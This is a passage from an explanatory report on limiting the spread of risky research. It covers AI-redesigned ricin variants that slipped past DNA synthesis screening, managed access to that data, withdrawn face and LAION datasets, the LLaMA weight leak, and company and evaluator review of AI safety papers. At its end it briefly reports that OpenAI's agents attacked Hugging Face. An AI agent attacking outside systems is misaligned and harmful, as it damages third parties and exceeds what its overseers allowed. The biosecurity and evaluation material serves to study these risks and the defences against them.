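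The secrecy ended sooner than they had expected. Other scientists who studied the strain found that its toxin was a hybrid of two known types, A and F. FDA researchers published a draft genome of the strain in late 2014, and the following year a team led by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that existing antitoxin against type A neutralised the toxin.

The Californians withheld the toxin's sequence because of a specific danger, so it was clear when they no longer had a reason to. But the secrecy also made it harder for outsiders to check whether the toxin was really new, which prolonged the alarm about it.

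### Managed access to a 2025 paper

*Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues) in October 2025 under a more elaborate arrangement. The paper concerns companies that make DNA to order. A biologist who wants to test a protein sends one of them the DNA sequence that encodes it, and the company's software flags orders that resemble known toxins or pathogens.

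In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available AI tools to redesign the poison ricin for a workshop case study. The tools propose new sequences that should fold into the same shape as the original protein, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. The screening software at two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, missed thousands of the redesigned versions.

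The companies that could fix the problem therefore learned of it almost at once. The team also told a few trusted contacts, including some in government. A biosecurity official at the White House science office called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, using the computer security term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. Wittmann said in an interview published by Microsoft Research that the major screening systems had a fix for the ricin variants within a week or two.

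The team then tested whether the fixes worked for other proteins by generating more than 75,000 variants of 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a December 2024 preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reported that the patched tools caught on average 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work like the originals. The team had already briefed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of more than 40 companies and organisations, in about July 2024 and told its members how to get the updated software. The DNA companies therefore had several months' warning before the preprint.

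*Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce, according to The Tech (2025). The flu board had faced the same problem, since the details that another scientist needs to check a result are often the ones an attacker needs to use it. This time, a nonprofit called the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) agreed to store the sensitive material and decide who could have it.

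Anyone can read the paper. The restricted material falls into three tiers:

- The redesigned protein sequences.
- The sequences together with a record of which ones the screening software caught, which would help an attacker choose.
- The code that produced the sequences, which would save an attacker the work of assembling the tools himself.

A researcher who wants any of this material tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts decides, and successful applicants sign agreements with non-disclosure terms, as Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) explains. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author of the paper who works at IBBIS, said that most people with a good reason should get access. Rejected applicants receive the reasons and can dispute them. IBBIS may release the material once the danger has passed, and another organisation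 can take over if IBBIS closes. Alexanian and her co-authors gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely.

IBBIS is the kind of organisation the flu board lacked in 2012, but it has an easier job. The sensitive part of Fouchier's paper was largely a short list of mutations, which one careless recipient could have passed on in an email. IBBIS controls tens of thousands of sequences and a working set of programs, which are artefacts in the sense used earlier. It can't stop a skilled person from rebuilding them with the same free AI tools. Alexanian justified the restrictions only by saying that the data might make an attacker's work easier.

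The danger of the redesigned proteins is also uncertain. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reported that Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, welcomed the work but pointed out that the team had not made any of the proteins in a laboratory. Testing them would be hard to arrange because treaties against biological weapons might forbid it. James Diggans of Twist, a co-author, said his company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. That may mean that few people are trying to misuse made-to-order DNA, though Twist could not refer orders that its software had missed.

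Wittmann said the team spent 18 months to two years deciding what to publish and how, far longer than it took to find and patch the flaw. By the time the paper appeared, the AI tools the team had tested were two years old. Later authors could copy the arrangement and move faster, but only if they can find someone to run and pay for it.

### How many papers do journals stop?

Biology journals very rarely reject a paper because it is dangerous. The best-known figures date from the 2000s. The American Society for Microbiology began screening papers for security risks after the anthrax attacks of 2001. In one early count, its journals gave extra scrutiny to 313 of 13,929 manuscripts because they concerned pathogens on a government list, and sent two of them to the society's full publications board. Editors at the Nature group later reported flagging 28 of about 74,000 biology submissions over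 several years and rejecting none on security grounds.

Editors flagged roughly one paper in 2,600, which could mean that dangerous papers are rare or that editors don't recognise them. Many editors did little to look for them. When David Resnik and colleagues surveyed biomedical journals for a 2011 article, fewer than one in ten of those that replied had a written policy on dual-use research. The counts also leave out papers that scientists decided not to write and details they withheld. Researchers studying AI and nerve agents reported that their software had proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours, but they did not openly publish the structures.

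### US policy since 2025

American policy has increasingly focused on which experiments the government funds. A new policy on dual-use research and dangerous pathogens was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order telling officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. They missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay.

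The White House science office approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, and NIH announced it eight days later. The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that give a biological agent harmful new properties, such as spreading more easily, and could have serious consequences for society. Earlier policies relied mainly on lists of pathogens, but this one can apply to any biological agent. An independent body must review any experiment that might fall under the ban before the government will fund it, as Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years.

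Agencies had up to 120 days, until November, to issue detailed guidance. Until the guidance defines what counts as dangerous, scientists have to interpret some broad wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long wanted stricter oversight, thought the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. Huxiu also reported that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

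The virologist Wain-Hobson wrote in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He read it as generally allowing work that stays on a computer. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the science office will set up a group to monitor research that combines AI and biology, but that the policy does not outright ban using AI in hazardous projects.

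### Does review at publication come too late?

Critics of journal review argue that it catches very few papers and happens after the experiment, which is the most dangerous step. By the time the flu board met, the altered viruses were already in freezers in Rotterdam and Madison, and an accident could have released them whether or not the papers were published. The board itself wrote that institutions should manage such risks early in a project rather than wait for a finished manuscript. Refusing to publish also wastes what the experiment cost, and the researchers may still share what they learned in conversation or at conferences, as Fouchier did in Malta.

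This is a good argument for reviewing experiments before they start, but later review is still useful because scientists cannot always predict what they will find. The Californian researchers were investigating an infant's illness, and no funding panel would have expected them to report a possible new toxin. Grant reviewers also can't decide how much of the method a paper should contain before it is written. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, an August 2026 proposal, therefore recommends checks by both institutions and journals before submission, with vetted access to sensitive data and agreed criteria for removing details.

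The two kinds of review also cover different research. A funding ban could have stopped the ferret experiments, which needed government money and a secure laboratory. It probably would not have stopped the work on redesigned toxins, because Horvitz and Wittmann worked for a private company, used free software and made nothing in a laboratory.

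## What happened when AI research was withdrawn after release?

Before publishing, Wittmann and his colleagues decided who could have their redesigned toxins. Other AI researchers have reconsidered only after release, when strangers already had copies. Withdrawing a dataset or model is harder than deleting an announcement from a website, as CAISI did in 2026, because the things people have built from it survive when the original disappears. The best evidence concerns photographs of people, which researchers withdrew over concerns about privacy and consent rather than security.

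### Face datasets that outlived their websites

In 2019, two well-known datasets disappeared from their official websites. DukeMTMC contained video of people walking around Duke University, and researchers used it to train software that follows a person from one camera to another. MS-Celeb-1M contained about ten million photographs of roughly 100,000 people, which Microsoft researchers had gathered from the web. Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace, who investigate facial recognition databases, had drawn attention to how the creators of both datasets collected the images and who was using them. They verified roughly 300 citations of DukeMTMC, of which 143 came from researchers in China and 57 from researchers in the United States, according to the Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019).

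In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined what the removals had achieved. The three Princeton researchers listed 54 face and person datasets and chose the two most cited of those retracted by their creators. They added Labeled Faces in the Wild, an older dataset that was still online. They then collected papers that cited any of the three datasets or their derivatives, and Peng read a sample of 946 to see which had used the data.

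A sample of about a fifth of the citing papers included 73 uses of DukeMTMC or its derivatives in papers published in 2020, and 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives. If the sample was typical, the totals for that year were about 370 and 275. Some of the researchers may have run their experiments before the datasets were removed, since a paper can take a year to appear. The counts can't show how many more papers would have used the data if it had stayed online, but they do show that the removals were far from stopping its use.

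Most researchers did not need the original data. An earlier count by Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, in *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, found at least 135 papers that had used the Duke data after its removal, some at the field's leading conferences. At least 116 of them used a derived dataset, most often DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of pictures of individual people cropped from the videos. The three researchers could not find the original videos anywhere, so Duke's removal had apparently worked for the videos, but anyone could still download the cropped pictures.

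Microsoft had less success withdrawing MS-Celeb-1M. The original dataset was still available from Academic Torrents and Archive.org, and five derived datasets still contained its images. Peng and colleagues also found 21 GitHub projects that offered face recognition models already trained on the photographs, and all but one were still available. A company that downloads such a model benefits from the photographs without having a copy of them.

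Taking down the website also removed the licence, which had allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited redistribution. Three of the 21 GitHub projects included the non-commercial condition, and the other 18 had licences that allowed commercial use. Anyone who found the photographs on another site after 2019 could no longer easily check what Microsoft had permitted.

There is some evidence that use of MS-Celeb-1M later declined. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports that a December 2022 search found only four GitHub projects using it. However, the search relied on Google and may have missed projects that the Princeton team would have counted.

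Some people had good reasons to keep using the data. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) tests whether a model recognises people more easily if it was trained on their photographs. The researchers knew that Microsoft had removed MS-Celeb-1M, but they used a derived version from Imperial College London to test a realistic model. Complete removal would have made this privacy risk harder to study.

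### The cleaned version of LAION-5B

LAION, a German nonprofit, handled a much larger withdrawal more carefully. Its LAION-5B dataset paired about 5.8 billion links to web images with their accompanying text. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). His report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), included advice for people who already had copies of the dataset or hosted models trained on it.

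LAION took the dataset down on 19 December and urged users to delete their copies or remove the suspect links. LAION (2024) complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist only a day before Stanford released them, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. Earlier notice would have let LAION remove its own copy sooner but would have done little about the copies others had downloaded since 2022.

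On 30 August 2024 LAION released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B. Child-protection organisations had given LAION more than 16 million hashes of known abuse images and web addresses. By comparing these with its own hashes, LAION could remove matching links without anyone opening them. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported, though many of the removed links probably no longer worked.

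LAION also had to help people clean their old copies without giving them a list of links to abuse images, so it removed millions of other entries along with the suspect ones. Someone with the old dataset can delete every entry that is missing from the new one without finding out which links were illegal. This protects the victims better than publishing a list of corrections would, but it works only for users who want to clean their copies.

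At least some researchers switched to the cleaned version. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes a new dataset built from it. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that developers still widely use LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of images that a model rated as attractive. LAION has also filtered its later derived datasets, so continued use does not prove that people kept the illegal links.

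Cleaning the dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. An old version of Stable Diffusion, which the Stanford researchers had identified as the most popular model for generating explicit images, stayed easily accessible until the company Runway ML removed it in late August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Thiel praised LAION's work but said the next step was to withdraw such "tainted models".

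Finding all the affected models is difficult because developers don't always record where their data came from. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) traced LAION-5B to PLIP, a medical image model whose developers had used 32,000 images from the dataset without rigorously checking for abuse material. The images may all have been harmless, but a hospital using PLIP might not know of the model's link to LAION-5B.

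### The leak of Meta's LLaMA

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply for access if they agreed not to use the models commercially. A week later, someone posted a link to the whole package on the forum 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta asked for the copies to be removed.

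One of Meta's targets was a GitHub project called llama-dl, which helped people download the weights. In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) claimed copyright and argued that most of the copies other users had made of the project infringed it too. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 projects in the network, but the notice could not stop people from sharing the weights directly through BitTorrent.

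BitTorrent splits a file into pieces, and everyone who downloads it can pass pieces on to others. No central server holds the only copy, so the file remains available as long as the people sharing it have all the pieces between them. Their software checks each piece against a hash, so a copy from a stranger is as good as one from Meta.

Developers quickly built on both the leaked and the approved copies of Meta's models. In April 2023 the team behind Vicuna, a chatbot based on LLaMA, published only the differences between its weights and Meta's. Anyone who had Meta's weights could add the differences to them and get a working chatbot, so the team could share its work without breaking Meta's ban on redistribution. The leak became much less important in July, when Meta released Llama 2, which most companies could use commercially.

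The takedowns probably put off some casual users, who would have had to find a torrent instead of clicking a link on a familiar website. They also made Meta's objection clear to companies, whose lawyers might have been reluctant to approve products built on leaked weights. But anyone who wanted the models for private or malicious use could still get them.

### Why a host cannot recall a model

A downloaded model is an ordinary file that runs without contacting the host, so Hugging Face or GitHub cannot disable it by deleting the original. The smallest LLaMA model is about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it fits on a cheap memory stick.

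Modified versions are even harder to control. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small set of new examples. If *W* stands for the original weights and Δ*W* for the changes, the new model's weights are

*W*′ = *W* + Δ*W*

The file containing *W*′ still works after *W* is deleted. A host that searches for exact copies of *W* will miss it, because changing even one weight changes the hash.

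A developer can also share a small file, called an adapter, that contains only the changes to the model's weights. A common method writes these changes, Δ*W*, as the product of two smaller tables of numbers, *B* and *A*. Suppose one part of the model is a 4,096 by 4,096 table, or about 16.8 million weights. If *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096, the adapter can change the whole table with only 65,536 numbers. It contains none of the original weights, so a search for copied weights would find nothing. The adapter is useless without the original model, but a user needs only one surviving copy of that model.

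Developers can also merge two models of the same design, for example by taking a weighted average:

*M* = α*W*₁ + (1 − α)*W*₂

If α is one half, every weight in the merged model *M* is midway between the corresponding weights in the two originals. If a company then withdraws the first model, nobody can remove it from *M* by deleting part of the file, because no part contains only that model's weights. Someone who had the first model's weights and knew α could recover the second model by subtraction, but they would have to persuade everyone with a copy of *M* to replace it.

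A host can also find and delete some modified models by comparing their weights or reading their descriptions. This may be worthwhile if most people get their models from one or two websites, but it doesn't affect copies stored elsewhere.

### Retracted papers in training data

A paper's method can also survive in the text that developers use to train language models. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a large training dataset of academic papers, and found about 12,200, or nearly one in three. Among papers on health and biology, the share was 48 per cent.

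The same study drew 400 retracted papers at random from a larger list and found that other researchers had cited 212 of them at least a year after the retraction. Some may have cited a paper in order to criticise it. The study could confirm only 24 citations, too few to measure how common this was. None of the 24 mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results.

These figures show that a retraction notice on a journal's website often doesn't reach people who use the paper elsewhere. They don't show that secrecy failed, because journals usually retract papers for being unreliable and often leave the text online with the notice. If the three researchers in the invented example withdrew their chatbot paper, a collection might still include the text without the withdrawal notice. A model trained on that collection would not necessarily retain the method, but if it did,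 the researchers would have no simple way to remove it.

### The ban on discussing Roko's basilisk

An idea can spread without a file to copy. In July 2010, a user called Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, an online community interested in rationality and AI. He suggested that a powerful future AI might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped build it. The AI would have a reason to threaten only people who had thought about it, so merely reading the argument would supposedly put someone at risk. The argument became known as "Roko's basilisk", after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance. Roko intended it as a reason not to build such an AI.

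Most commenters rejected the argument, saying that once the AI existed, it would gain nothing by punishing people for what they had already done. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, called Roko an idiot in a comment, deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the topic. He wrote at the time that he wanted to prevent nightmares and avoid giving a future AI a motive for blackmail.

Yudkowsky later said on Reddit that he had never thought Roko's version was right. Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* quotes him as explaining that he was shocked that someone would publish an idea they believed could harm readers, and that he worried another version might work. In 2014 he argued that experts should never publicly discuss such a hazard, even to explain why it fails, because someone might fix the flaw. He admitted that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko and had not foreseen the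 reaction.

The ban drew attention to the argument. Editors at RationalWiki, a separate website, inferred from the ban that LessWrong's members believed Roko. The members could not easily correct this because the ban also covered their objections, so RationalWiki remained the main source on the affair for several years. By 2014, *Slate* and the webcomic *xkcd* had mentioned the basilisk. A later LessWrong post, *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, announced that the ban was over and called it an ineffective way to teach people to handle real hazards carefully.

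Successful censorship, like a successful archive recall, is hard to notice. A commenter on that post pointed out that Reddit's moderators often remove comments without telling their authors, who may never notice. Yudkowsky instead announced his decision in capital letters to people who had already read the post. Removing it quietly within minutes might have worked better.

The ban also distorted the idea as it spread. RationalWiki's editors thought Roko was promoting Yudkowsky's plans for AI, when he was criticising them. Copies of LLaMA's weights, by contrast, were identical to the original. If a dangerous method depends on precise details, losing them in retelling may offer some protection. Losing detail offers less protection against an idea hazard, and the ban made it harder to find the objections that might have reassured anxious readers.

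### What withdrawal did apart from secrecy

Withdrawal can be worthwhile even when copies survive. Someone filmed on Duke's campus may reasonably want the university to stop distributing the footage, even if other websites continue to share it. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised after its removal and acknowledged that the team had broken the university's research ethics rules. LAION removed links to private photographs of children that Human Rights Watch had reported, but the photographs stayed on the websites that hosted them.

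Withdrawal can also signal that people should stop using something, but only if its creators explain why they withdrew it. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", which gave researchers no reason to delete their copies. The Duke apology did not appear on the dataset's official page, which stopped loading. Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts* points out that even creators who wanted to warn users often could not, because they had no way to contact everyone who had downloaded the data.

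A permanent warning on a withdrawn dataset's old page can help. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) gives the example of Tiny Images, a dataset withdrawn over offensive labels. The website Papers with Code kept a page for it with a notice that nobody should use it. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes that government agencies or industry groups publish lists of withdrawn benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), since the original developers may have disappeared.

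Publishers can discourage researchers from using a withdrawn dataset. In 2019 a retired engineer downloaded more than 2,900 photographs of children from websites about autism and posted them on Kaggle, Google's data-sharing site. He labelled half the children autistic, although nobody could check the diagnoses. Kaggle removed the dataset by May 2022, but he put it on Google Drive, and other Kaggle users posted what appeared to be copies. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications* found at least 90 publications that cited a version of it. In late 2025 Springer Nature began retracting 38 publications that had used the dataset and alerted other publishers. This did not recover the photographs, but it gave researchers who wanted to publish a strong reason not to use them.

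Withdrawing a dataset can also stop outside researchers from examining it. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) found pornography and racist and sexist material in LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. The paper nevertheless opposed retracting the dataset, because large companies kept similar collections secret and outsiders had few others to study. It recommended a stricter licence that would limit the dataset's use outside research. A licence can't stop someone who intends to ignore it, but this one would have let other researchers check what the dataset contained.

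## How are safety-relevant AI papers reviewed before publication?

Duke, Microsoft and LAION acted after release, but AI companies and conferences have focused mostly on checks before release. Few companies publish the rules for these checks, so outsiders know about them mainly from researchers who had disputes with reviewers. This probably makes company review look worse than it usually is.

### GPT-2 in four steps

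In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper explaining how its text generator GPT-2 worked but released only the smallest of the model's four versions, with 124 million weights. It released the version with 355 million weights in May, the one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account, the gaps between releases gave the company time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew.

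Four outside research groups studied the larger models in the meantime. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the average score was 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the full model. The small final increase made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. But terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. They tested four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but in August it had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate.

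OpenAI released the full model anyway, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had said in August that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plans. But it set no threshold, so it is hard to say what result would have stopped the release.

Other groups were already rebuilding GPT-2 from its published description, and by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five that had succeeded. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained his own version and planned to publish it, but decided against it after talking to OpenAI's staff and others. Two graduate students at Brown University published theirs that month and put the computing cost at about $50,000. Nvidia, the chip company, trained a similar model more than five times as large. Because OpenAI had published the method, withholding the trained model delayed replication by roughly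 as long as a competent group needed to find the money.

By November, other developers had released larger models. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI, which had staged the release of its own model, Grover. He told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

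Staged release also depends on nobody leaking the later stages. In 2022 Stability AI let people use Stable Diffusion on its servers before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The developer normally chooses who gets early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that outside testers might expect to lose access if they shared unflattering results, and proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose the testers instead.

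### MIRI's decision to stop publishing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, went much further than OpenAI. MIRI (2018) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. In an ordinary review, a paper is published unless someone gives a reason to hold it back.

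Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that MIRI had earlier "tried paranoidly" to make sure its work on logical induction was safe to release. Logical induction is a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, and it has no obvious practical use.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, thought it was very hard to tell in advance whether a safety idea would also help someone build dangerous AI, and he was prepared to wait a long time before releasing one. Some ideas might resemble interval arithmetic, which gives guaranteed upper and lower limits for an answer. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so a safety idea like it would be worth spreading as widely as possible. Other ideas might be more like probability theory, which can't identify a cat in a photograph by itself, but which the inventors of machine learning relied on. Publishing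 a safety idea of that kind might help someone build dangerous AI years later.

He also argued that secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences they had not yet considered. They reported that their discussions ranged more widely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. These are the impressions of people who already favoured the policy, but it is plausible that the prospect of disclosure inhibits thinking, and reviewing finished drafts would not prevent that.

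Some of MIRI's reasons for the policy had little to do with danger. Writing papers takes time, and Soares thought that hardly anyone outside MIRI was using its results. He expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism, and he thought MIRI would feel most of these effects in full. The announcement set no date for re-examining old results and gave outsiders no say.

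In late 2020 MIRI reported that its private research had made much less progress than it had hoped, and it began to abandon much of that work. Because so little of the research is public, outsiders can't judge whether any of it was dangerous. Other researchers also can't learn much from the failure, which is a loss in a field where several groups may try the same idea.

### Google's "sensitive topics"

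In 2020 Google, which already reviewed papers for trade secrets, added a check that had more to do with the company's reputation than with attackers. The Reuters journalists Dave and Dastin reported that December, citing internal web pages, that researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before studying a "sensitive topic". The dozens of topics included facial analysis, location data, China, the oil industry, religion and bias in Google's own services. Google justified the check to its staff by saying that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

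Some interventions came much later than the planning stage. Shortly before a paper on content recommendation systems was published, a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The draft had raised concerns that such systems could spread disinformation and cause political polarisation. The published version says the systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The authors also removed every reference to Google's products, including YouTube.

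"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models," a paper closer to AI safety, showed that a language model can repeat personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. The researchers and Google's reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about it. The researchers then cut a discussion of how such leaks might infringe copyright or break European privacy law, and Google published the rest. The cut made the paper less informative for regulators without making it much less useful to attackers.

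Google had an ordinary reason to make that cut, because a plaintiff could quote its own scientists' legal opinion in court. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, said that its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. But Margaret Mitchell, a senior scientist at the company, warned that if Google blocked suitable research for reasons unrelated to good peer review, "we're getting into a serious problem of censorship".

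Timnit Gebru, who led Google's AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell, had co-written a paper on the harms of large language models. In November 2020 managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff from it. She asked who had objected and exactly what they had said, and offered to arrange her departure if Google would not meet her conditions. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru says it fired her.

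Dean said that the paper focused on possible harms and ignored work on reducing them. He also told staff that reviewers needed two weeks and had received the paper a day before its deadline. Some colleagues replied that Google rarely enforced the two-week rule. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review. Dave and Dastin could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through the sensitive topics process.

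Dean may have been right that the paper was one-sided, but a conference's peer reviewers can deal with that, and they had accepted the paper. Google's reviewers judged a paper that criticised a technology central to the company's business, and Gebru could not appeal to anyone independent. The paper came out in March 2021, with Mitchell listed under a thinly disguised pseudonym. By then the dispute had made it far better known than it would otherwise have been.

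### Embargoes and approvals inside the companies

By 2025, researchers at DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, faced tighter publication rules. Seven current and former research scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to the *Financial Times*, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing, as Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) relays. One researcher could not imagine the company now publishing its 2017 work on the transformer, the design behind most modern language models.

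The scientists described a six-month embargo on papers of strategic value, which points to a commercial motive, although a delay of that length could also give a company time to repair a flaw. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, they also said DeepMind had held back research that showed Google's models performing worse than others or revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

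The *Financial Times* reported that one of the blocked papers described a vulnerability in ChatGPT, and that managers feared releasing it would look hostile. A person close to DeepMind denied that the company blocked papers about security flaws, and said it routinely published such work after giving the affected company a chance to fix the problem. The disagreement is hard to settle because the sources on both sides were anonymous, but DeepMind staff had published work on at least one serious flaw in ChatGPT in 2023.

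Several people who left OpenAI complained about its reviewers too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, told Fortune (2024) that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI faced a "chilling effect". He blamed the growing influence of the communications and lobbying teams. Miles Brundage, who led a team on preparing for advanced AI, left in October 2024 and said it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. Fortune (2024) noted that others at OpenAI had run into trouble over research before him. In 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive, criticised a board member, Helen Toner, for co-writing a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's.

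Brundage's account is useful because he did not object to review in principle. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy and thought some limits were reasonable in a company, but he left because the limits had become too tight for him.

In 2025 the argument spread to OpenAI's economists. According to *WIRED*, at least two employees left because they thought the company had become reluctant to publish unwelcome findings, such as evidence that AI would replace jobs. One of them, Tom Cunningham, moved to METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do without human help. He told colleagues in a parting message, relayed by Gizmodo, that the economic research team was more or less working as OpenAI's advocacy arm. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied in an internal memo that OpenAI both researched AI and put it into the world, so it should work on solutions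 as well as publish on problems.

Kwon's answer would justify doing other things besides publishing, but it is a weak reason to withhold a sound result. Selective publication is also hard for readers to detect. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, insiders thought OpenAI preferred to promote positive findings, such as a report that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day. Even if that figure is accurate, readers would get a misleading impression if OpenAI had withheld less flattering results.

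Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published long policies on when a model is safe to release. None appears to have published a policy on research papers that specifies who can block publication, how long they have to decide and how an author can appeal. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally does not publish research that would advance AI capabilities, but that statement does not specify who decides whether to publish safety research that would also advance them.

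A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large AI developers to publish certain safety documents. Developers may cut material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of material they removed and why. No similar rule seems to protect a researcher whose manager wants a paragraph removed from a paper.

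### What outside evaluators may say

Companies also review reports by outsiders they allow to test their models. METR (2026) began its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a "note on independence". METR wrote that it had worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement and that, because it had received sensitive information, "OpenAI's comms and legal team required review and approval of this post". METR had published the same warning in 2025 with its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

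In return, METR could test a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that lacked the usual safeguards and read its raw chain of thought, the notes a model writes before it answers. An ordinary customer could have done neither. An evaluator who refuses a company's terms can write more freely but gives up this kind of access. When METR tested two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025, DeepSeek was not involved and so had no say over the text, but METR could use only what was publicly available.

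The cuts METR has described were modest. When a LessWrong reader asked whether the redactions to its 2025 report on GPT-5 affected the conclusions, Lucas Sato, answering for METR, said they did not. METR had removed details of a checklist on which OpenAI gave it assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato thought the review was reasonable because METR did not intend the report as formal oversight. That is a fair defence as long as governments and journalists don't treat such reports as formal oversight either.

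A right of approval matters even if a company never uses it harshly. OpenAI could in principle have refused to approve a conclusion it disliked, and METR would have known this while drafting.

### The Hugging Face investigation

METR negotiated narrower terms in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they were free to describe the general scope and terms of the work, but that otherwise "OpenAI was able to redact any non-public information from this post".

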